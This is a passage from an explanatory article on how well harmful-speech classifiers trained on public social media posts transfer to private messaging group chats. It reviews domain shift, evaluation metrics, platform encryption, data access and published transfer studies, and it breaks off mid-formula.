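# Do harmful-speech classifiers trained on public posts work in private group chats?

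## Classifiers, messaging platforms and domain shift

A harmful-speech classifier is a model that scores messages for harm. Harmful speech includes hate speech (attacks on people for their identity, such as their religion or ethnicity), harassment, threats and other abuse. Social media companies use classifiers to flag posts for removal or moderator review, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse there is on a platform. Most published classifiers were trained on public posts, especially from Twitter (now X).

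Much everyday conversation takes place in group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. Anyone who wants to detect abuse there will usually have to start with a classifier built for public posts. The platform that supplied the training posts is the source platform, and the chat app is the target platform. There are good general reasons to expect more errors on the target platform. Few researchers have had messages to test on from private groups, meaning chats that people can enter only when a member adds or personally invites them, so it is hard to establish how many more errors classifiers make there.

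### From collected posts to a flag

Harmful posts are a small share of what people write, so annotators labelling a random sample would read a great deal of harmless text for every useful example. Researchers therefore search for posts that are likely to be harmful. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that 73 used keyword or hashtag searches, 26 gathered comments on pages or accounts likely to attract hate, and 25 took posts from selected high-profile users. Many combined several methods. The share of harmful posts in such a dataset depends on how the posts were found, so it is a poor estimate of the share on the platform.

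Annotators then label each post. The simplest scheme has two labels, harmful or not. More often, annotators first decide whether a post is harmful and then pick a type or a target. The labels are less standard than their names suggest. Of the 135 datasets, 23 came with no definition of hate speech, and 41 used one that their creators had written.

To train a classifier, a developer typically takes a language model such as Google's BERT, which has already learned from a large body of general text, and fine-tunes it by continuing the training on the labelled posts. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers until it scores posts with the harmful label near 1 and the others near 0. The classifier then flags every message that scores at or above a threshold, such as 0.5. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Developers usually choose the threshold using data from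 the source platform too.

Finally, the developer tests the classifier on labelled posts held back from training. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that this procedure assumes the training data, the test data and all future cases come from the same distribution. A good score on held-back tweets is evidence that the classifier will work on similar tweets.

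A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do the same job without fine-tuning. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, for instance that the model should flag threats against a person but ignore swearing, and supplies it with each message. To change the rule, the developer edits the policy, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need new labels and more training. The output is often a plain yes or no, but the developer can ask for a rating and set a threshold on it. The model still needs to be tested on the target platform. A written policy seldom contains what the members of a chat know about each other, and developers need labelled messages from such chats to measure how often the model is wrong.

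### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier runs on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful: 80 / 120 = 0.67.
- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 0.80.
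- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 40 / 900 = 0.044.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.

F1 for the harmless class, which treats "not flagged" as the correct answer, is 0.97 here. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, is 0.85. Many studies report only macro F1, which can make a classifier look better at detecting harmful messages than it is, since the harmless class is usually easier. A classifier that flagged nothing would get 90% of these messages right and have a macro F1 of 0.47, even though its F1 for the harmful class would be zero.

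Recall and the false positive rate each use one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it also depends on prevalence, the share of all messages that are harmful. If harmful messages become rarer, precision falls even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

### Who can read a chat

Messaging apps contain several kinds of space, some hardly more private than a public website. A direct message goes from one person to another. People can join a private group only if a member brings them in, but anyone can join a public-link group through a published link. A channel is a broadcast feed in which subscribers cannot post directly. Discord also has "servers", which are community spaces divided into rooms. Discord calls these rooms channels too, but ordinary members can usually post in them.

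Entry rules determine which people can see a message, but whether the company can read it depends on encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a chat can read its messages. Weaker forms protect a message on its way to the company's servers, where the company can decrypt it. As of December 2026, five large platforms handle encryption of text messages as follows.

| Platform | Direct message | Private group | Space open to the public |
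|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The two people | Members | Public-link group: whoever joins. Channel: anyone, and the company |
| Signal | The two people | Members | Public-link group: whoever joins |
| Telegram | The two people and the company, except in "secret chats" | Members and the company | Anyone, and the company |
| Instagram | The two people and the company | Members and the company | Anyone who joins, and the company |
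| Discord | The two people and the company | Members and the company | Whoever joins the server, and the company |

On WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption covers personal messages in both direct and group chats. WhatsApp still knows which phone numbers belong to a group, along with the group's name, description and picture, and uses this information to ban groups that it thinks are abusive. The encryption does not keep Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, from receiving anything that a member sends to its chatbot, Meta AI, even from inside a group. Many businesses also store their customer messages with Meta, so WhatsApp does not count those chats as end-to-end encrypted. Channels are separate from private messaging, and WhatsApp (2025) says in its channels policy that it collects the posts and that its detection tools include classifiers, human review and user reports.

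Signal's operator has less information about chats. Every conversation is encrypted end to end, with no setting to turn this off, and according to Signal's *Group chats* the service has no record of a group's members or title. Groups hold up to 1,000 people and can admit newcomers by link. Encryption is little obstacle to a researcher studying a public-link group on either app, because joining makes the researcher's phone one of the devices in the chat.

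Telegram group chats are not end-to-end encrypted, despite the app's reputation as a secure messenger. Telegram encrypts ordinary chats, including groups, only between the device and its own servers, where it keeps the messages. End-to-end encryption applies only to secret chats, which Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption, Secret Chats* defines as one-on-one. The digital-rights group EFF (2022) had to correct its own guide on this point. Telegram says that it splits the decryption keys between jurisdictions and has never disclosed user messages to a third party, but it still has the technical ability to do so. Telegram groups can hold 200,000 members, and anyone can view the entire history of a public group. A study of "Telegram groups" may therefore concern something much closer to a web forum than to a family chat.

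Instagram had offered end-to-end encryption for direct messages since 2023, but users had to switch it on and could do so only in some regions, as Sifaoui (2026) notes in *Built to fail*. Meta withdrew the option on 8 May 2026, citing low use. The company can now access the content of messages, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. Discord has encrypted voice and video calls end to end since March 2026, except on stages meant for large audiences. It has no current plans to do the same for text, citing the difficulty of the engineering work. EFF reports that the company has also cited content moderation.

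Telegram, Instagram and Discord could run a classifier on their own servers, for private groups as well as public ones. On WhatsApp and Signal, the classifier would have to run on members' phones.

### Why the training posts are public

Researchers have mostly used data that was easy to get. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 70 drew on Twitter, 15 on Facebook, 13 on the comment sections of news sites, 11 on YouTube and 10 on Reddit. *HatePRISM* (2025), another survey, found X (formerly Twitter) in more than half of the studies and listed WhatsApp among the platforms that fewer than a tenth had explored. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) reviewed 140 publications in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* and attributed Twitter's lead mainly to easy access before it became X, when a researcher could send keywords to the platform's data interface and receive matching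 posts from across the site.

Nobody can run that search across private groups. A researcher has to find a willing member of each group and then pay annotators to read long stretches of harmless talk. Shahi and Majchrzak observe that good training data are expensive and slow to gather even from public sites. This gives researchers a strong reason to reuse existing public datasets.

Consent is the harder obstacle. In *WhatsApp Explorer*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) describe a tool for data donation, in which users consent to export their own message history to researchers. The export is technically easy, because WhatsApp lets any participant archive a conversation. But the donor cannot consent for the other people in the chat. Researchers must either ask everyone, which may be impractical, or anonymise the messages well enough that nobody can recognise the others. Garimella and Chauchard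 anonymise the messages, and to protect privacy they do not ask for one-to-one conversations or small groups, so even donated data can leave out the most private chats.

Access to public messages has also narrowed. Telegram's *Terms of Service for Content Licensing* forbid using data from the platform to train, validate or benchmark AI models, though they allow for exceptions. Duong (2026) reports in *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use* that the company has extended the ban to all users and outside services. Open Terms Archive, a monitoring project, lists a June 2025 change that bars developers from using X's content to train or fine-tune large AI models. Such terms are another reason to keep using old collections of tweets, and anyone planning to test a classifier on Telegram messages should read Telegram's terms first.

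### Three ways in which the data can differ

Domain shift is any difference between source and target data that can change a classifier's error rates. To state it exactly, let x be the text of a message and y its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Each platform has a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of text and label. It can be factored in two ways:

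p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the mix of messages, p(y) is the prevalence of harm, and p(y|x) is the probability that a message with a given text is harmful, or loosely, what the text means. Any of these can differ on the target platform, but the usual test on held-out posts assumes that they are all the same.

The first difference is in the mix of messages. An amateur football team's chat is full of "yep", "who's driving" and strings of emoji, which rarely appear in a dataset built from keyword searches. The correct label for "yep" may be the same in both places, but the classifier was trained on few such messages and may score them erratically. Researchers can detect this shift using only unlabelled messages from the target platform. They can compare message lengths and vocabulary with those in the source data, or train a second model to tell the two sets apart. If that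 model does much better than chance, the mixes differ. This does not prove that the classifier makes more errors, since it may handle unfamiliar small talk well. On an encrypted platform, even detecting the shift requires messages that the company does not hold.

Prevalence might be 30% in a training set that researchers built by searching for slurs, and one message in 500 in a family's group. Without labels one can estimate it only by making an assumption. If harmful messages look the same on both platforms, and harmless ones do too, so that p(x|y) is unchanged, then recall and the false positive rate carry over and

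share flagged = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The prevalence estimate depends on error rates that are in doubt. Suppose the classifier from the table above, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.044, flags 6% of the messages in a set of chats. The equation then gives a prevalence of about 2%. But if friendly insults have raised the false positive rate in those chats to 6%, the classifier would flag the same share of messages even if none were harmful.

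A change in meaning is the hardest kind of shift to handle. "You're dead" may well be a threat under a stranger's public post, but it is probably a joke among friends who have just finished a card game. Conversely, "nice shoes" is harmless in most places but can be harassment in a class group that has mocked one pupil's shoes for weeks. In both examples p(y|x) has changed while the text is identical, so unlabelled messages cannot show the difference, however many there are. Somebody who understands the chat has to label them. How much of the shift counts as a change in meaning depends on what the classifier receives as x. If x includes the preceding messages as well as the latest one, the card game may be part of the input, and some of the apparent change in meaning becomes a change in the mix of messages.

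The three shifts seldom occur separately. If prevalence changes while p(x|y) stays fixed, then by Bayes' rule the mix of messages also changes, and so does p(y|x) for any text that is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. A move from public posts to a private group could easily change all three at once, and a lower F1 on the chats would not show which one caused the drop.

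## What tests of transfer have found

Researchers have often trained a harmful-speech classifier on one public dataset and tested it on another. The score usually falls, sometimes by more than 30 points. Tests on chat messages are much rarer, and there appear to be none on messages from real private groups. The closest study used Instagram direct messages that teenagers had donated. Two classifiers trained on public data missed at least 60% of the harassing messages, but the test set contained only 40 of them.

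### Moves between public platforms

In 2018, EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, ran a task called Cross-HaSpeeDe, in which teams trained hate speech classifiers on Facebook comments and tested them on tweets, or the reverse. Corazza, Menini and colleagues (2019) report in *Cross-Platform Evaluation for Italian Hate Speech Detection* that the best system for Facebook had an F1 of 0.83 on unseen Facebook comments but only 0.61 on tweets.

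The two test sets differed in several ways. The Facebook comments were longer on average, and 68% of them were hateful, compared with 32% of the tweets. A classifier trained on mostly hateful data may flag too readily elsewhere, and this alone can lower its score. For example, a classifier with the same recall (0.95) and false positive rate (0.35) on both platforms would have a macro F1 of 0.82 on a test set that was 68% hateful and 0.74 on one that was 32% hateful.

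Corazza and colleagues later trained their own model on tweets, and it had a macro F1 of 0.80 on the same Twitter test set. The earlier score of 0.61 was therefore not simply due to the tweets being harder to classify. Transfer loss is the difference in score, on the same target test set, between a classifier trained on source data and a comparable one trained on target data. The gap between 0.61 and 0.80 is only a rough estimate of this loss because the two models had different designs.

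Changing the dataset can cost as much as changing the platform. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on four English datasets and tested each of the resulting classifiers on all four. Three of the datasets go by their creators' names (Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta) and the other is OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset. They all consist of tweets. The macro F1 scores were:

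| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

On average, classifiers scored 18.1 points lower on another dataset than on the one they were trained on. Individual results ranged from a fall of 35 points to a rise of 14. The rise came from the classifier trained on OLID, which scored 0.77 on OLID and 0.92 on Founta because the Founta test set is easier. A classifier trained on Founta scored 0.93 on the same test set, so the transfer loss was about 2 points. Comparing scores down a column of the table gives the transfer loss because the test set stays the same, while comparing them along a row also includes differences in test difficulty.

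The Waseem and Hovy dataset was the worst source of training data. Waseem and Hovy had labelled tweets as racist, sexist or neither, but only 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets were still available when Swamy and colleagues downloaded the dataset. The classifier trained on it may have done poorly because it learned about abuse almost entirely from sexist tweets, while the other three test sets covered abuse more generally.

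### Topic, definition and class balance

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) tried to separate the effects of topic and definition of abuse. They fine-tuned BERT on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which annotators had marked as toxic if they were rude, hateful or otherwise likely to make people leave the discussion. They then tested it on tweets from the Founta dataset and the Waseem and Hovy dataset.

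The classifier caught 94% of the tweets labelled "abusive", 62% of the "hateful" ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones. It also recognised 96% of the normal tweets. The macro F1 of 0.90 for the whole test does not reflect the low detection rate for sexist tweets, because abusive tweets outnumbered them by about eight to one and had far more effect on the score.

The datasets' definitions explain much of this pattern. Founta's "abusive" label covers strongly rude or hurtful language, which is close to Wikipedia's "toxic". A tweet can be sexist without being rude, and the Wikipedia comments gave classifiers few examples of that kind to learn from. A developer who uses a toxicity classifier to look for sexism in a chat has changed both the task and the platform.

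Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko identified topics with a topic model, which groups texts by the words they tend to share. More than half of the Wikipedia comments were about matters such as editing, sources and copyright. When the researchers removed the harmless comments on these topics from the training data, the classifier caught slightly more of every type of harm. Recall rose from 26% to 30% on sexist tweets and from 35% to 40% on racist tweets. Accuracy on normal tweets also rose, from 96% to 97%, so the classifier was not simply flagging more tweets of every kind. These gains are small compared with the gap between 94% and 26%, which suggests that in this test the definition mattered more than the topic.

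Two of their other results are relevant to chats. When they trained only on comments about Wikipedia business, the classifier called many normal tweets toxic, apparently because its training data had no harmless text on other subjects. Small talk in a chat might cause the same error. The classifier also did badly on harmless swearing. It got only 26% of the normal tweets right in the topic that consisted mostly of profanity, though very few normal tweets fell into that topic.

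Work from 2026 finds large drops too. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, trained models on posts from Wykop.pl, a Polish social network, with labels for harmful content in general. She tested them on Facebook comments about a female celebrity, with labels for misogyny. She also trained the same models on other comments from the Facebook set, which makes it possible to calculate transfer loss. The macro F1 scores for her two base models, a Polish version of BERT and a similar model called HerBERT, were:

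| Model | Trained and tested on Wykop | Trained on Wykop, tested on Facebook | Trained and tested on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

Polish BERT trained on Wykop scored 31 points lower on Facebook than on Wykop. The version trained on Facebook comments reached only 0.753, so about 19 points of the drop came from transfer and the other 12 from a harder task. HerBERT's transfer loss was 25 points. These losses reflect a change of definition as well as platform, and the Facebook test set had only 174 comments. Its labels are also uncertain. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, labelled the comments, and an expert decided where they disagreed. When the expert independently labelled 100 comments, GPT-5.5 agreed on 79.

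Gajewska also tested HerBERT-Guard, a classifier trained on many types of unsafe content. Without training on either of her datasets, it scored 0.686 on the Facebook comments, much better than the models trained on Wykop posts but worse than those trained on the Facebook comments. Broader training data may reduce transfer loss, though this is one result on a small test set.

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger fall. A multilingual BERT trained on OLID had a macro F1 of 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, a hate speech dataset whose creators had searched for terms about people's identity. In the MLMA test set, 88% of the messages counted as offensive, so a classifier that flagged everything would have done better, with a macro F1 of 0.47.

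Ren and colleagues tried several ways of adding messages from the target dataset, MLMA, to the training data, and the best English result was 0.538. By that comparison, transfer loss accounted for about 11 points of the 36-point fall. They attribute the fall mainly to different labelling standards, but they also find that results across languages follow the class balance of the target data, and their experiment cannot separate these two causes. Other recent work concerns language more than platform. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trains a classifier on each of 14 languages and tests it on all the others.

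A drop of 10 or 20 points on chat messages would thus be normal by the standards of public data. It would show that private chats pose a special problem only if the test also used the same definition of harm for both public posts and chats, and included a model trained on chats.

### WhatsApp role-play and Telegram channels

Corazza and colleagues extended the Italian experiments to WhatsApp, using ten chats from an earlier study of cyberbullying. Lower secondary school pupils had role-played the chats, taking parts such as bully and victim. Annotators had marked each expression that amounted to cyberbullying, including insults, discrimination and aggressive statements. Corazza and colleagues counted any message containing such an expression as hate speech. They also joined consecutive messages by the same pupil, since some pupils sent one word at a time. This gave 1,640 messages, of which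 595 (36%) were hate speech.

A neural network trained only on the WhatsApp messages had a macro F1 of 0.754. Adding the researchers' Facebook, Twitter and Instagram data to the training set raised it to 0.796, and raised F1 for the harmful class from 0.694 to 0.739. Public posts can evidently help a developer who already has some labelled chats. This may just be because they add training data, as the WhatsApp training set had fewer than 1,000 messages. Adding data from other platforms raised scores by a point or less on Facebook and Instagram, which had larger training sets, and lowered the score by 1.6 points on Twitter.

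The experiment cannot show how well a classifier trained only on public posts would work on WhatsApp, because both training sets included WhatsApp messages. Corazza and colleagues left the other combinations of training and test platforms to future work. They also split the data at random by message. Because there were only ten chats, the training and test sets almost certainly contained parts of the same conversations, in which the same pupils may have repeated the same insults. The model's score on a new chat could be lower.

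Role-play is also a weak substitute for real bullying. In the pupils' chats, several people replied to one another, as in a private group, but they wrote insults because the exercise called for them. More than a third of the messages were harmful, and there was little of the ordinary talk that makes false alarms a problem in real groups.

In *Introducing an Abusive Language Classification Framework for Telegram*, Wich, Gorniak and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned six German BERT models on existing datasets, mostly of tweets, and tested them on public Telegram channels without training them on any Telegram data. The models had macro F1 scores between 75.0 and 83.8 out of 100 on their own test sets, and scored about 12.5 points lower on average on Telegram.

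The best single model was trained on tweets about Covid-19. Its macro F1 fell from 82.3 on tweets to 71.9 on Telegram messages, and its F1 for abusive messages fell further, from 71.8 to 55.0. This model probably had an advantage, because the Telegram channels were full of arguments about the pandemic and Wich and colleagues labelled the messages by the same rules as the tweets. A majority vote, which marked a message as abusive if at least four of the six models classified it as abusive, scored slightly higher, at 73.2. Perspective API, Google's service for scoring the toxicity of text, reached 70.5. Wich and colleagues chose both the voting rule and the threshold for Perspective by their scores on the test messages, so these two figures are somewhat inflated.

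The choice of test messages is a more serious problem. For each of seven classifiers (the six models and Perspective), Wich and colleagues took 50 messages it had flagged and 50 it had not, then added 30 messages from each of 15 common topics. Flagged messages were therefore far more common in the sample than in the channels. This makes recall look too high, because the sample included too little of the abuse that every classifier had missed. It also makes the false positive rate look too high, because the sample included too many harmless messages that a classifier had flagged.

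This distortion made false alarms look at least two and a half times as common in Wich and colleagues' sample as they were in the channels. Assuming that 3.1% of channel messages were abusive, they calculated that 83% of the messages flagged by the majority vote would be harmless. Given the vote's macro F1 of 73.2, this implies that it flagged between 8% and 10% of the harmless messages in the sample. But the 3.1% was the share of all channel messages that the vote had flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it cannot have flagged much more than 3% of the harmless messages in the channels. The true share of harmless messages among those flagged could therefore be well below 83%.

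The paper also has an error in its class counts. It lists 968 neutral and 126 abusive messages, a total of 1,094, but the test set had 1,149. The 126 is probably a misprint, since the 15.8% printed beside it would fit 181 abusive messages.

Even a perfect sample from these channels would be weak evidence about private groups, because Wich and colleagues left out groups and private chats. They began with 51 channels from a list of German hate actors and followed mentions and forwarded messages to find others. The messages are public statements to an audience, so they resemble tweets more than conversation among friends. The study also had no model trained on Telegram data, so the performance lost in transfer is unknown.

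### Donated Instagram messages

The best available evidence comes from *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, in which Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on real private messages. Twenty-six people aged 12 to 18 donated their Instagram archives, which contained 80,053 direct messages. They were part of a larger study of suicide risk, which had recruited some young people because of a recent crisis or experience of cyberbullying. Software removed names, locations and other identifying details before the researchers read anything.

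Annotators labelled 14,604 of the messages. They read the ten messages before each one and decided whether it was harassment, which the instructions described as abusive, threatening, degrading or otherwise harmful behaviour towards a person or group. Lu and colleagues were interested in harassment that the teenage donors received, so they excluded messages the donors sent. They also removed three messages they had used as examples for a language model. Of the 7,525 messages in the final test set, 40 were harassment, or about one in 190, even though researchers had selected the young people partly for being at risk.

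Lu and colleagues compared three systems:

- Toxic-bert is a widely used, freely available toxicity classifier. The researchers tried giving it whole conversations, but it did much better on single messages, probably because it had learned from short texts.
- The ensemble combined 30 classifiers of several designs by majority vote. Its training data were public datasets of harassment and cyberbullying from several social media platforms.
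- The language model was Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. It received written instructions and the 50 messages before the one it had to judge. If it called a message harassment, it ran a second time with more cautious instructions and made the final decision.

| | Toxic-bert | Ensemble | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing messages caught, out of 40 | 13 | 16 | 24 |
| False alarms, out of 7,485 harmless messages | 135 | 82 | 109 |
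| Recall | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| F1 for harassment | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Macro F1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

All three systems classified 98% or slightly more of the messages correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would have been correct on about 99.5%. The language model caught the most harassment, but it still missed two in five harassing messages, and more than four in five of its flags were wrong.

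The F1 scores are low partly because harassment was rare. If a third of the messages had been harassment, as in several public datasets, the ensemble's F1 would have been 0.56 instead of 0.23 with the same recall and false positive rate. Recall does not depend directly on prevalence, so the low recall of the two publicly trained classifiers is better evidence that they had trouble with the messages. This evidence is less clear for toxic-bert because Lu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave it the highest F1. When harm is rare, that usually means a high threshold and so a lower recall.

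With only 40 harassing messages, the recall figures are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.20 to 0.48 for toxic-bert, 0.26 to 0.55 for the ensemble and 0.45 to 0.74 for the language model. These intervals treat the messages as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if many of the 40 came from the same few quarrels. The totals don't show whether the language model caught the same 16 messages as the ensemble plus eight more, or a largely different set. Its lead would be much more convincing in the first case.

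The labels add further uncertainty. Two annotators independently labelled each message and agreed on 97.2% of them, but they used the harassment label so rarely that chance alone would have produced almost 97% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.112. These figures imply that both annotators labelled the same message as harassment only about 25 to 30 times and disagreed about some 400 messages. A third annotator settled the disagreements and must have decided at least ten of the 40 harassment labels. Some of the systems' errors may therefore be on messages that careful people would also disagree about.

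The comparison also favours the language model, because Lu and colleagues revised its instructions over dozens of rounds, guided by its performance on the labelled evaluation set. By the end, the instructions for the second run included a reminder that harassment is rare in ordinary conversations and several warnings not to overthink. These changes may have been sensible, but instructions tuned on one set of messages usually do worse on the next. The same is true of toxic-bert's threshold. The ensemble learned from separate public data, so its result is probably the least inflated of the three.

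Lu and colleagues conclude that context is critical, but their main comparison does not isolate its effect. Llama 4 Scout is much larger than the other models. It also had a written definition of harassment close to the one annotators used, three examples from the data, and 50 earlier messages. Any of these could explain its lead. Running the same model on the final message alone would have shown how much the conversation contributed.

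Many of the language model's misses that Lu and colleagues examined were insults about someone the message did not name, such as a remark that all of a girl's pictures were hideous. The cautious second run cut false alarms from 156 to 109, but it may also have added to these misses. Lu and colleagues think it caused the model to miss some of the less explicit harassment.

The study does not measure transfer loss. Lu and colleagues would have needed a classifier trained on private messages to do that, and 40 examples of harassment are too few to both train and test one. They also did not report how the publicly trained systems score on public posts under the same definition. The recall of 0.40 might be due to the private setting, the teenagers' language, the definition of harassment or a weak classifier. The result is still a good reason to test a publicly trained classifier before using it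 on private messages.

### Workplaces, developer chats and Discord

Email between colleagues is also private, though it is usually longer and more formal than chat. In *Say 'YES' to Positivity*, Bhat, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) looked for toxic language in 938,035 emails from an information technology company. Perspective API flagged only about 0.1% of the material. A model for detecting microaggressions, meaning subtle slights against a group, produced mostly false alarms. Annotators also read about 800 random sentences and judged 0.29% of them toxic. That is only two or three sentences, too few for a reliable estimate of Perspective's recall.

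Bhat and colleagues were also looking for different kinds of harm, including sarcasm, stereotyping and malicious gossip as well as open abuse. They then built a dataset with about 1,200 toxic sentences, using filters and a classifier to find likely examples. A sentence counted as toxic if at least one of three annotators thought so. Only about 100 of the toxic sentences were offensive, a category that covered profanity, threats, harassment and similar abuse. Most were impolite in subtler ways. They conclude that datasets of offensive language and hate speech are unsuitable for detecting toxicity at work. This is persuasive for their broad definition, but a company that only wanted to detect threats might get a different result.

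In software developers' chats, detectors have made the opposite error, flagging harmless messages as harmful. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) evaluates five detectors, four general-purpose and one built for software engineering, on 4,120 messages from Gitter, a chat service popular with open-source developers, and 6,533 comments on code. None performed well enough for practical use. They often flagged people for humbly calling themselves stupid or an idiot, and they misread words that are usually toxic but have a technical meaning in software. Friendly insults in private groups could well cause similar errors.

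Despite such results, developers build tools for private settings with public data. *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) presents a system for detecting and rewording toxic messages in organisations. Its detector was trained on 80% of a dataset of tweets and validated and tested on the rest, so an employer would need to check it on messages from its own staff.

Researchers have Discord data suitable for testing transfer, but not yet a clear measure of transfer loss. Fillies, Peikert and Paschke (2023) released 88,395 labelled Discord messages in *Hateful Messages*, of which 6.42% were hate speech. The writers whose ages were known averaged under 20. The messages come from public chats, so they cannot stand in for those of a private group. But a tester could use them to check how well a classifier trained on tweets works on young people's chat before collecting private messages.

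As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a current model on messages from real private groups. Llama 4 Scout dates from early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. They might well do better on the Instagram messages, but nobody seems to have published that comparison either. Even a good result there would not show how they handle group chats, where several people talk at once and share a history the models have not seen.

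### The studies ranked by closeness to a private group

The table starts with the study closest to a private group. The order depends most on whether the messages had a restricted audience, then on whether they were real, and then on whether they were chat messages.

| Study | Messages tested | Main result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Teenagers' real direct messages on Instagram | Two publicly trained classifiers caught 13 and 16 of 40 harassing messages | Very few harassing messages; no model trained on private messages |
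| Bhat and colleagues | Real emails from one company | Perspective API flagged about 0.1% | Email, with a very broad definition of toxicity |
| Corazza and colleagues | Role-played WhatsApp chats | Adding public data to chat data raised macro F1 from 0.754 to 0.796 | No test of public data alone |
| *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* | Developers' chat messages and comments on code | None of five detectors was good enough for practical use | Specialised technical language |
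| Wich and colleagues | Public Telegram channels | Macro F1 fell by about 12.5 points on average | The classifiers' own flags determined much of the test sample |
| Gajewska | Public Facebook comments | Transfer loss of 19 and 25 points for two models | The definition of harm changed with the platform |
| Cross-HaSpeeDe | Public tweets | F1 of 0.83 on Facebook and 0.61 on Twitter | The hateful share fell from 68% to 32% |
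| Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko | Public tweets | Recall of 94% for abusive tweets and 26% for sexist ones | No model trained on the target data |
| Swamy and colleagues | Public tweets | Macro F1 fell by 18.1 points on average | The platform stayed the same |
| Ren and colleagues | A public hate speech dataset | Macro F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431 | 88% of the target messages were offensive |

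## Differences in language, length and format

Chat messages differ from public posts in length, spelling, choice of language and use of pictures. Any of these differences could have lowered the scores in the tests so far, and each tends to cause a different kind of error. A tester can check for several of these differences before anyone labels a private message.

### Single words and forwarded essays

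Most texts in public training sets are short. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) uses three well-known datasets of tweets and Wikipedia comments in which the average item has about 30 tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or part of a word.

Chat messages can be much shorter or much longer than public posts. Someone typing quickly may send "are you", "actually" and "serious" as three messages, but people also pass long texts from group to group. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021) spent a year collecting messages from over 5,000 political groups in India, all of them public-link groups. After they removed spam and kept only Hindi and English, the average message had 89 words. They then labelled whether posts about Muslims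 were fear speech, which tries to make people afraid of an ethnic or religious group. The fear speech posts averaged 500 words and the others 464.

Posts with and without fear speech were both long, so fear speech does not explain the length. The researchers had picked posts with at least one word from a list of terms related to Muslims, and longer posts are more likely to contain one. Political parties also use such groups to spread their messages, so even the figure of 89 words is a poor estimate of message length in a family's chat.

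### Cutting and splitting long texts

The BERT-type models that Saha and colleagues used accept at most 512 tokens. Software usually truncates longer texts, keeping the start and dropping the rest. If a threat is in the dropped part, the classifier never receives it, so lowering the classification threshold will not reliably help. Truncation can also spoil the training data, because a post may keep its "harmful" label after losing the harmful part.

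Saha and colleagues had only enough computing power for 256 tokens. A 500-word post has at least 500 tokens, so their models received about half of it at most. They tried giving two multilingual models different parts of each post, with these macro F1 scores:

| Part of the post | XLM-RoBERTa | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| First 256 tokens | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Last 256 tokens | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| First 128 and last 128 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

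XLM-RoBERTa scored six points higher when it used both ends of a post instead of only the start. One fear speech post printed in the paper opens with invented history and ends by demanding that readers share it, so both ends carry useful clues. But multilingual BERT gained nothing in macro F1, so a developer can't rely on this fix. A much older method that summarises the whole post as a list of 100 numbers scored 0.69, which beat XLM-RoBERTa on the first 256 tokens. A likely reason is that XLM-RoBERTa did not see the rest of each post, but the researchers did not test it on whole posts.

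Another option is to split a long text into parts, score each part and keep the highest score. The classifier then receives everything, but every part is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier flags a share f of harmless parts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless text of k parts is

1 − (1 − f)^k

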